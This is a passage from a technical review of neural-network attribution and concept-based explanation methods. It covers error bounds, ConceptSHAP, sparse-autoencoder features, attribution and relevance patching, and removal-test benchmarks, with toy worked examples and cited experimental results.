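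*ConSim* (2025) uses gradient times input to score concepts for individual predictions, citing Fel and colleagues' proof for the last hidden layer. That proof doesn't cover a head like this one. Gradient times input ranks concept 2 first here, although removing either concept has the same effect.

### Bounds on the errors

Kůr and colleagues describe concept methods in a form that also covers nonlinear heads. An encoder E turns the activation vector into a representation of each concept, and a decoder D rebuilds the activation vector from these representations. The original head g then makes a prediction from the rebuilt vector:

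f_A(x) = g(D(E(h(x))))

Scores computed from the concept representations explain f_A, which may differ from the original model f. The framework measures the damage with three errors, each a root mean square over inputs:

- **Reconstruction error:** the distance between the original and rebuilt activation vectors.
- **Fidelity error:** the difference between f and f_A.
- **Model completeness error:** the smallest error that any head could achieve when predicting f from the concept representations.

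They are related by

model completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L·(reconstruction error).

The first inequality holds because decoding and then applying g is one of the heads included in the minimum. The second assumes g is Lipschitz, meaning its outputs for two activation vectors differ by at most L times the distance between the vectors. Applying this to each original vector and its rebuilt version, then squaring and averaging, gives the bound.

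In the toy network, a single concept along (1, 1) rebuilds the activation vector (3, 1) as (2, 2), which is off by √2. The linear head has L = |w| = √5, so the two predictions can differ by at most √10, or about 3.16. They are 5 and 2, a difference of 3. Heads built from linear layers and ReLUs also satisfy the assumption. For a deep head, multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid L, but it may be far larger than necessary.

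The scores have a further error of their own. Attribution error is the typical gap between f(x) and the baseline output plus all the scores. Additivity error is the same gap measured against f_A, and by the triangle inequality

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error.

In the ReLU example, the concepts lose no information, so the fidelity error is zero. The additivity error is still 1 for removal, 1 for insertion and 4 for gradient times input.

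The additivity error is zero when the decoder and head together are affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. The output is then b + Σ a_i·v_i, where v_i represents concept i. All three methods give concept i a score of a_i·v_i, so the scores and b add up to f_A(x). The encoder can still be highly nonlinear, because the scores are computed from its output.

For a curved head, Kůr and colleagues assume that the gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. They then prove

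additivity error ≤ M·√(E[|C(x)|⁴]),

where C(x) lists all the concept representations. The proof compares the head with a linear approximation twice, once for all the concepts together and once for each separately. Each comparison adds at most M/2 times the squared length of C(x).

A ReLU head doesn't satisfy the assumption, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and no finite M covers the jump. Smoothing the corner makes M finite, but the bound is still too loose to be useful. If we replace the ReLU in the example with ln(1 + e^(10z))/10, which nearly coincides with it, then M is 5 and |C(x)|² is 2² + 3² = 13. The bound is 65, while the actual errors are still about 1, 1 and 4.

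The bound was even looser in Kůr and colleagues' experiments on a ResNet-50. With a nonlinear decoder and 50 concepts just before the final layer, the bound was 1,726, while the additivity errors were 4.46 for removal, 2.40 for insertion and 0.09 for gradient times input. The decoder contained ReLUs, so its true M is infinite, and the bound of 1,726 depends on an estimate of M from sampled points. All these experiments used a linear head, so they did not test deep heads.

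More concepts didn't reliably improve the attributions either. Going from 5 concepts to 50 reduced the fidelity error, but it raised insertion's additivity error from 0.78 to 2.40 and hardly changed its attribution error.

### ConceptSHAP

Shapley values sum to the payoff for any head, so they have no additivity error. ConceptSHAP, which Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies them to concepts, but uses a completeness score as the payoff instead of the model's output. The completeness score v(S) of a set of concepts S is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that remains when only those concepts are available.

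Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that checks whether an odd number of features are present. Only the full set of features has any value, so with two features, each gets 0.5. They point out that TCAV might miss such concepts because it measures only the slope along one direction at a time.

In one experiment, the researchers found four concepts in a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Together the concepts had a completeness score of 0.97. To test what each concept did, they added five of its closest phrases to the end of every test review. Before the change, the average prediction was 0.516, with higher values meaning more positive.

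| Concept | Frequent words in its closest phrases | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with its phrases added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, even, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

(The scores sum to 0.90, although efficiency requires 0.97.)

Concepts 1 and 4 push predictions in opposite directions, but both have positive scores because both help the network classify reviews correctly. Concept 1 moves predictions the most, yet concept 2 has the higher score. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 picks up mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses.

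ConceptSHAP is global because accuracy is a property of a dataset. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes averaging local scores as one way to get global ones. ConceptSHAP's scores are also averages of local scores, since accuracy is an average over examples. But those local scores would explain whether a prediction was correct, not how large the logit was. A version for single classes averages over the examples of one class, so it doesn't explain individual predictions either.

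Applying the definition exactly also takes a lot of computation, because each set of concepts needs its own small network, trained so that the original head predicts the labels as accurately as possible from that set alone. Four concepts have 16 subsets, but the 53 concepts that Yeh and colleagues found in a network for recognising animals have about 9 quadrillion.

### Shapley values for the concepts in one image

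*Explain Any Concept* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) divides a single prediction among regions of an image. The Segment Anything Model, which HU-MCD also uses, outlines the regions, and each region counts as a concept. The value of a coalition of regions is the class probability when all other regions are masked. Because these concepts are parts of the input, the "head" is the whole classifier. The scores show which objects mattered but not which patterns inside the network represented them.

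To save time, Sun and colleagues train a small surrogate model for each image. Its input is a list of ones and zeros showing which regions are present. The surrogate learns to turn this list into features for the classifier's final layer, which stays fixed. The classifier processes only enough masked images to train the surrogate, which then handles the 50,000 samples used to estimate the Shapley values.

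The scores therefore divide the surrogate's output, and any difference between the two models' outputs is a fidelity error. Sun and colleagues describe the learned part as a simple linear network. If it is linear throughout, the surrogate's logits are sums over regions, so the surrogate can't represent a logit that rises only when two regions appear together, as in the ReLU example.

An earlier method in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) instead saves time by considering only coalitions of a region's neighbours, which are the regions that touch it or belong to the same concept.

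*LCE* (2024) drops the surrogate and applies the approach to ultrasound images, where masking causes a new problem. Benign tumours look much like the black blocks that hide the absent regions, and the classifier gave an entirely black image a 96% probability of being benign. If it gave the real image 99%, the contributions of all the regions would add up to only 3 percentage points.

The outlines can also overlap. When two regions overlap by more than 90%, LCE discards the smaller one. *ShapBPT* (2026) objects that Explain Any Concept calculates its scores once, on the regions the segmentation model proposes, and cannot refine a region that mixes several things.

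### Features from sparse autoencoders

In language models, the concepts are often the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the head consists of all the layers after the one where they were found. *SAGE* (2025), which is unrelated to the relative of SHAP with the same name, gives the standard equations. For an activation vector a, the feature activations s and the rebuilt vector â are

s = ReLU(W_e·(a − b_pre) + b_e)

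â = W_d·s + b_dec

Training minimises |a − â|² + λ·Σ s_i. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero.

The second term also makes the reconstruction worse. Suppose one feature has a direction of length 1, the activation vector extends 3 units along it, and λ is 1. The loss (3 − s)² + s is smallest at s = 2.5, so the rebuilt vector is half a unit short even though the direction is exactly right.

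Researchers often keep the difference e = a − â as a separate part, so that

a = W_d·s + b_dec + e.

Including e gives the head the original activation vector, so the model's output doesn't change. Like the orthogonal complement in MCD, e contains whatever the named concepts don't cover, but it need not be perpendicular to them.

The error can matter a lot. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied sparse-autoencoder features in the language model Pythia-70M. Removing the error terms from the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, made performance collapse. Removing them from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. (An MLP is the block of ordinary neurons that follows attention in each layer.) An explanation that lists only features can therefore omit something the model's performance depends on.

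Shapley values could in principle divide the output among these features. *MinShap* (2026) defines the value of a set S by setting all features outside S to zero, decoding the result and running the rest of the model. Inactive features are null players, so they can be left out of the calculation, but an input with 20 active features still has about a million coalitions.

MinShap avoids this cost by assuming that a feature that adds almost nothing to a small set also adds almost nothing to any larger set that contains it. According to the paper, this should hold approximately for sparse autoencoders because their features should behave almost additively. The ReLU example violates the assumption because concept 1 adds nothing to the empty set but adds 1 once concept 2 is present.

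### Estimating the effect of an intervention

Activation patching measures what one part of a model does by changing its activation. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that call for different answers, then repeats the first run with one component's activation copied from the second and records how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so this is slow for large models.

Attribution patching estimates all the changes from two forward passes and one backward pass:

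estimated change = (new activation − original activation)·gradient

In the ReLU example, replacing concept 1's contribution of 2 with 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimated change is −2. Raising the contribution from 0 to 2 increases the output by 1, but the estimated change is 0 because the ReLU starts inactive.

Averaging the gradient along the path, as integrated gradients does, fixes both errors. The sum moves between 3 and 5 and the ReLU is active for half the path, so the estimate is 2·0.5 = 1. The estimate is exact because only one concept changes. With five evenly spaced points instead of an integral, it is 0.8 or 1.2, depending on which end of the path the points include.

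Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with LRP's context vector, the ratio of relevance to activation. Under LRP-0, this ratio equals the gradient for a ReLU, so RelP would make the same two errors here.

RelP can do better with the smooth functions that many language models use instead. One of them, SiLU, multiplies z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). At z = 1, its output is 0.73 and its slope is 0.93. RelP uses the output divided by the input, 0.73, rather than the slope. This equals the amount the output falls when z drops from 1 to zero. RelP also holds the divisor in normalisation layers constant, as other LRP methods for transformers do.

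Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts. The model had to say who received an object, and the second prompt swapped the two people's names. Four of the eight models gave these correlations with the measured effects (attribution patching first, then RelP):

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
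| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP is clearly better for most components, though it is less impressive on Qwen2 7B, the largest model. A high correlation doesn't guarantee the right magnitudes, because estimates that were all twice the true effect would still have a correlation of 1 with it.

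These results are for whole components. Sparse-autoencoder features were tested in groups instead, on a task in which Pythia-70M had to match verbs to singular or plural subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. RelP selected groups about as good as those from integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. A group can work well even if the scores of its individual members are inaccurate, so this is weaker evidence than the correlations.

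*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives reason to doubt that RelP's advantage is general. Li and Subramani applied RelP and a version of integrated gradients to five language models and six tasks. The two methods' scores for the same components had an average rank correlation of only 0.36.

For each method and task, they collected the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. Of the components that either method selected for a task, only 23% were selected by both. Integrated gradients' selections for two different tasks overlapped more, at 56%.

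Deleting the components that integrated gradients selected reduced accuracy much more than deleting random ones. The extra loss averaged 56% of the original accuracy, compared with 11% for the components RelP selected. The methods were much closer for individual neurons, at 57% and 52% in Gemma 2 2B. The two studies tested somewhat different versions of RelP, because Li and Subramani held attention weights constant and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not.

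### SHAP scores from a probe

It takes less computation to replace the rest of the language model with a small classifier, called a probe, and explain that instead. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They scored the features with SHAP, then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the difference between its logits for "wonderful" and "awful".

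For a linear probe, the size of the SHAP scores correlated at 0.26 with the size of the effects measured by intervention across 116 features. The correlation was 0.28 for a probe with one hidden layer, and integrated gradients on that probe gave a nearly identical result. None of the correlations with the direction of the effects differed significantly from zero. On the nonlinear probe, the attribution methods correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the intervention effects.

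SHAP is exact for the linear probe, so inaccurate Shapley values can't explain the weak match. The probe and GPT-2's later layers are different functions, and a feature that helps the probe predict sentiment may have little effect on the words GPT-2 produces. The experiment therefore tests the use of a probe as a substitute for the head more than it tests SHAP.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that SHAP scores for individual sentences predicted the direction of effects better than scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, the correlations among active features were 0.14 for individual sentences and −0.31 for the averages. They conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, but for a linear probe it necessarily does, because of how the scores are calculated. A feature's score for one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its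 average activation in a background sample. Its average score over many sentences is therefore its weight times the difference between two sample means. Both samples came from the same dataset, so the sign of that difference is mostly due to chance. The probe's raw weights avoid this problem, and their correlation with the direction of the effects was 0.41 across the 116 features.

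## What do removal tests and user studies show?

Sarpong and Commey point out that all complete attributions pass a check on their sum. Researchers therefore usually rank them with a removal test. They delete the highest-scoring features first, rerun the network after each deletion, and plot the output. If the network relies on those features, the output should fall quickly. Researchers usually summarize the result as the area under the curve, where lower is better.

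An insertion test instead adds the most relevant pixels to an empty image, so a larger area is better. For text, Sarpong and Commey describe two simpler measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction drops when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it drops when only those words remain.

These tests depend only on the order of the scores, so for the toy network, relevances of 2 and 3 get the same result as relevances of −95 and 100.

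### The filler can decide the winner

Most image classifiers can't process an image with missing pixels, so something has to fill the gaps. The choice of filler matters even for the toy network at (2, 1):

| Filler | Output without x1 | Output without x2 | Best feature to remove first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | tie |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | x1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | x2 |

Removing both inputs gives the same output in either order, so only the first removal affects the comparison. The αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ranks x1 first, scores better with a filler of 1, while LRP-0, which ranks x2 first, scores better with a filler of −1. The two rules tie with a filler of 0.

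Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Back to the Baseline* that the best ranking depends on the filler even for linear models, which have no ReLUs. For y = x1 + 3·x2 at (6, 1), setting a feature to zero lowers the output by 6 for x1 and by 3 for x2, so x1 should be removed first. If removal instead lowers a feature by 1, the output falls by 1 for x1 and by 3 for x2, so x2 should go first. Gradient times input gives the best order in the first case, and the plain gradient gives it in the second.

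(Picard and colleagues state the second result for added noise between 0 and 1. That appears to be a sign error, since such noise raises the output when a weight is positive, and the best order is then the reverse of the gradient's. The best order still depends only on the weights, so their general point survives.)

They also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, and the deletion rankings changed greatly with the filler. Insertion rankings were more stable, but this was because a method's score depended mostly on how soon it restored images like those the network had been trained on. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data.

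Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, found that the direction of removal matters too. They compared integrated gradients (IG), LRP and saliency, which is the absolute size of the gradient. One filler copied content from random training images, and another used a diffusion model, an image generator, to paint in something plausible. The rankings, from best to worst, were:

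| Filler | Most relevant removed first | Least relevant removed first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training images | IG, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, IG |
| Diffusion model | LRP, saliency, IG | IG, LRP, saliency |

IG ranks either first or last, depending on the set-up. Across 40 set-ups, which also varied the network and the size of the removed regions, Blücher and colleagues got 17 different rankings when they removed the most relevant regions first and 23 when they removed the least relevant first. They warn that someone could promote almost any method by choosing a set-up that suits it.

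Researchers had seen signs of this earlier. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* noted that different evaluation strategies produced conflicting rankings. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing pixels ranked by IG made the output fall fastest at first, but it then levelled off. The review links the fast start to adversarial examples (small changes that fool a network without removing much of what it normally uses), a problem LRP didn't have.

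### Separating the test from the filler

Blücher and colleagues use random removal of regions as the baseline. If the probability of the original class averages 0.2 over the whole random-removal curve, removing the most relevant regions first can lower this average by at most 0.2, but removing the least relevant first can raise it by up to 0.8. A gentler filler for the removed regions raises the baseline, which leaves more room for methods to differ in the first test and less in the second.

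The random average depends most on the filler, but also on the network. When two ResNet-50s were compared, only one still recognised the original class in images mostly covered with a constant colour, because its training had taught it to ignore blank patches. People can't judge how much a filler disrupts a network just by looking at the image.

Their proposed score, symmetric relevance gain (SRG), combines both directions:

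SRG = (area with the least relevant removed first) − (area with the most relevant removed first)

A higher SRG score is better, and a random ranking scores zero on average with any filler. SRG reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 set-ups to 7, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score fell from at least 0.011 to 0.0005.

SRG can't remove the dependence on the filler in general, though. In the toy network, a ranking with x1 first has an output difference of 0, 1 or −1 when the filler is 0, 1 or −1 respectively, so the verdict still changes with the filler. Picard and colleagues found the same problem in practice when they tested 10 fillers and 12 attribution methods, with SRG rankings as unstable as the others. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues saw more agreement because they used fillers that left too much information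 in the image.

A good filler should remove information without making the image unlike the network's training data. None of the existing fillers that Picard and colleagues tested did both. A realistic filler can restore the evidence it was meant to remove. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator used to replace the snow will probably paint more snow. Picard and colleagues instead optimised an image to make all the activations entering the last layer zero. This gave a better trade-off, but each network needs its own version, so comparisons between networks use different fillers.

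Training networks on images with missing regions can also avoid the problem, but it takes a lot of computation. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, instead used synthetic images of birds from which they could remove a whole part, such as a beak, and still have a complete image rather than one with a hole in it. However, a method that works on synthetic birds may not work as well on photographs.

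Newer benchmarks often use several kinds of test. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) applied ten metrics to five methods, including LRP, on satellite and aerial images, because metrics designed for ordinary photographs may not suit such images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for the insertion area minus the deletion area, so a high score on that measure is no longer independent evidence that an explanation is good. The paper also uses other measures, such as the smallest deletion that changes the predicted class, and two different ways of perturbing the images.

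### Shapley values against LRP

Chormai and colleagues ran a removal test to choose the attribution methods for their work on subspaces. They removed 16 × 16 patches and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. Lower scores are better:

| Method | VGG16, first version | VGG16, second version | NFNet-F0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 5.78 | 4.91 | 3.64 |
| Shapley sampling | 4.91 | 4.64 | 3.77 |
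| Integrated gradients | 6.18 | 6.23 | 4.88 |
| Gradient times input | 7.08 | 6.24 | 5.16 |
| Random order | 8.32 | 7.85 | 5.42 |

LRP and Shapley sampling beat the other methods on all three networks. Shapley sampling is clearly ahead of LRP on the first VGG16. LRP's lead on NFNet-F0 is much less convincing, because the gap of 0.13 is no larger than the biggest error margin reported for Shapley sampling, which ran on only a tenth of the images. Chormai and colleagues also used this test to choose LRP's γ for NFNet-F0. They chose 0.1 because it gave less noisy heatmaps, although 0.01 scored slightly better (3.54).

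Blücher and colleagues later compared more methods using SRG, on a ResNet-50 with images divided into 25 regions. Here higher is better:

| Method | SRG |
| --- | --- |
| Shapley values, same filler as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, worst filler tried | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Removing one region at a time | 0.33 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 |
| Gradient times input | 0.05 |

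Shapley values do better when they are computed with the same filler as the test, but they beat LRP even with a different filler. Changing the filler doesn't remove their other advantage, which is that they are computed by deleting the same 25 regions that the test deletes, while the LRP scores are averages over the pixels in each region. It therefore isn't surprising that Shapley values do well on this test. LRP gets fairly close with a single backward pass.

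### Testing one direction

The same test can evaluate a concept subspace. Chormai and colleagues sent only the relevance in that subspace back to the image, then removed patches in the order given by the resulting heatmap. They did not change the network.

They first kept a single direction out of the whole layer. PRCA, which searches for the direction with the highest average relevance, did better than the alternatives (lower is better):

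| What they kept | VGG16 with LRP | NFNet-F0 with LRP | VGG16 with Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole layer | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.30 |
| A random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 | 8.82 |
| The most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 7.30 |
| The first PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 | 6.07 |
| The first PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 5.75 |

On NFNet-F0, the PCA direction was worse than a random one, which fits its negative average relevance on that network.

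PRCA's results are impressive given that it uses only one direction out of hundreds. It beat the whole layer in two of the six settings that Chormai and colleagues tried, both with VGG16 and LRP. They think this is because PRCA filters out evidence against the class, which hides mildly relevant features in the ordinary heatmap. In the other four settings, the whole layer did slightly better. On a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, PRCA scored 3.80 and PCA 3.89, with error margins of up to 0.42, so this comparison doesn't show which is better.

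### Why random subspaces improve the score

DRSA divides the layer into several subspaces, so Chormai and colleagues modified the test. Each subspace gets its own heatmap and a list of patches ranked from most to least relevant. At each step, they remove the next patches on every list. If the subspaces represent different things, such as a ball and a basketball court, they remove parts of both early.

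With four subspaces, the scores were (lower is better):

| Division of the layer | VGG16 with LRP | NFNet-F0 with LRP | VGG16 with Shapley |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.54 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 2.96 |
| NetDissect | 3.36 | not tested | 3.30 |
| DRSA using activations only | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.76 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.52 |

NetDissect groups channels by concepts that people have labelled in images. With Shapley values, it did worse than random subspaces on both versions of VGG16, so named concepts are not necessarily a better guide to what the network uses.

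For VGG16 with LRP, DRSA improves on the undivided layer by 3.16, and random subspaces achieve 1.90 of that, or about 60%. The share is about 85% with Shapley values and about 20% on NFNet-F0. Comparison with the undivided layer therefore overstates DRSA's benefit, and random subspaces are the right baseline.

Part of the improvement from random subspaces may arise because four lists can remove up to four times as many patches per step as one. If the area is measured over steps rather than over the fraction of the image removed, the output falls faster even if the subspaces are meaningless.

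Each random subspace also produces a different heatmap, so their removal lists start in different parts of the image. This can help when the evidence is redundant. If a network can recognise a zebra from either its head or its legs, removing some of each may weaken the prediction more than removing all of the head first.

Chormai and colleagues measured how different the heatmaps are with a separability score. The score is the sum of the highest relevance each input receives from any concept, minus the total relevance of the strongest concept. In the toy network, with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) as concepts, the highest relevance is 2 for x1 and 3 for x2. The stronger concept totals 3, so separability is 2 + 3 − 3 = 2. If the two hidden neurons are the concepts instead, the highest relevances are 4 and 2 and the stronger concept totals 6, so separability is 4 + 2 − 6 = 0.

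For VGG16 with LRP, separability was 2.16 for random subspaces and 7.24 for DRSA. Noise can give even random subspaces a score well above zero, because the score takes the highest of four values for each patch, and random fluctuations raise that value.

DRSA still beats random subspaces in all six settings, usually by much more than the error margins. Its advantage over the version that uses only activations and ignores the network's response is smaller, and it disappears on NFNet-F0, where both score 1.96.

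### Deleting whole concepts

MCD finds subspaces by clustering activations. Vielhaben and colleagues tested it by deleting concepts from photographs. They assigned each location to the concept most active there, then removed the concepts in order of relevance and filled the gaps by inpainting. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed. The fraction matters because some methods find much larger concepts than others, and deleting more of an image lowers accuracy more.

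Deleting concepts reduced accuracy faster with MCD than with its k-means version or ACE, an earlier method that groups image segments. With one-dimensional PCA concepts or the perpendicular version of MCD, accuracy stopped falling after the first deletion, so only the first concept seemed to matter.

As Vielhaben and colleagues point out, one concept that covers the whole object would produce the sharpest fall in this test, but it would provide no more information than an ordinary heatmap from LRP or Shapley values. A steep curve is therefore good evidence only if several concepts contribute to it. DRSA's test is less exposed to this problem because it removes patches within each concept, so one concept that covers the object just gives an ordinary ranking of patches.

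Counting concepts has a similar weakness. MCD needed far fewer concepts than PCA to reach an η of 0.5 (4.8 against 146.7), but a single concept with enough dimensions would also reach it. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also measured the distance between subspaces, based on the angles between them, which is 0 for identical subspaces and 1.57 for perpendicular ones. The average was 1.19 for MCD's concepts and 0.83 for the k-means concepts, which fits the researchers' impression that the k-means concepts were hard to tell apart. They formed that impression by inspecting three classes themselves, so it is fairly weak evidence by itself.

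### Do concepts have to be perpendicular?

The test results for MCD and DRSA conflict on whether making concepts perpendicular reduces their faithfulness to the network. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude from the deletion test that it does, but DRSA requires perpendicular subspaces and does well in its own test.

Overlap between subspaces doesn't explain why MCD's concept count is so much lower than PCA's. The perpendicular version of MCD also needs 4.8 concepts, because making each subspace perpendicular to the earlier ones doesn't change their combined span, and η depends only on that span.

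The deletion test is better evidence, but it covers only two ways of making concepts perpendicular. PCA puts as much variation as possible into its first direction. The perpendicular version of MCD assigns the first subspace everything it shares with the others. Both procedures favour the first concept, so it isn't surprising that one concept dominated. DRSA adjusts all its subspaces together, and its objective rewards a balance between them.

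So the MCD results are stronger evidence against those two procedures than against perpendicular concepts in general. Vielhaben and colleagues mention clustering methods designed to find perpendicular subspaces but didn't test any. Their experiments also used the last hidden layer, while most of the DRSA experiments used earlier layers.

Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA with interpretable basis decomposition, a method that allows overlapping concepts. On the ResNet18 that classifies places, DRSA scored 2.16 and interpretable basis decomposition scored 2.57 (lower is better), with error margins of up to 0.40. Interpretable basis decomposition also used single directions learned from labelled concepts, so even a clear difference wouldn't have isolated the effect of overlap. A fair test would run MCD and DRSA on the same layer, with the same number of dimensions and the same images.

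### Finding a watermark

A removal test can't show whether a network relies on the right features. If a classifier recognises cartons by a watermark, a good explanation should rank the watermark highly, and removing it should lower the classifier's score.

VGG16 uses the watermark of Chinese characters on many carton photographs. Chormai and colleagues could see which of the four DRSA subspaces captured it by looking at a few example heatmaps for each.

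Chormai and colleagues then used that subspace's relevance to detect the images in which the network relied on the watermark. The detector had an AUROC of 0.909, which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the problem scores higher than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5. SpRAy, an earlier method that groups whole LRP heatmaps, reached 0.842 with the same number of groups. Chormai and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage when a spurious cue appears in different places, since heatmaps of the same cue then look less alike.

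They also tried to remove the cue's influence. Subtracting all of the subspace's relevance from the carton logit would remove other evidence too, so they subtracted only the amount above its average for carton images:

excess relevance = max(0, R_k − average R_k)

The test used cartons and four classes the network often confuses with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the images that weren't cartons reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer on watermarked images recovered 4.8 points, but requires making those images first.

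The result shows that a concept subspace can help repair a model as well as describe it. But researchers already knew about this watermark, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone would notice an unfamiliar cue by looking at DRSA heatmaps.

### What people learn from explanations

Heatmaps can be hard to read even when the question is simple. When Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, they trained networks on photographs with captions printed on them. They then tested each network without the captions to learn whether it relied more on the caption or the picture. Fifty people judged from heatmaps which mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

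*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heatmaps help people predict a classifier's output. The 1,150 participants studied examples and then predicted the output for new images. Heatmaps could help people notice that a classifier was using the background to tell huskies from wolves, but none of the heatmap methods helped on a harder task about a classifier's mistakes. Standard measures of faithfulness also poorly predicted which heatmaps would help people, so a heatmap with a better removal score isn't necessarily more useful.

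*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) finds concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation and shows people examples of each one. On the same benchmark, it improved significantly on earlier methods in two of the three tasks. Its importance scores don't divide the logit, so the result supports showing people concepts but not any particular way of dividing a prediction among them.

People can also trust an explanation too much. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM heatmaps, on nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people more confident in the network's predictions, even wrong ones, but didn't help them enough to tell which were right.
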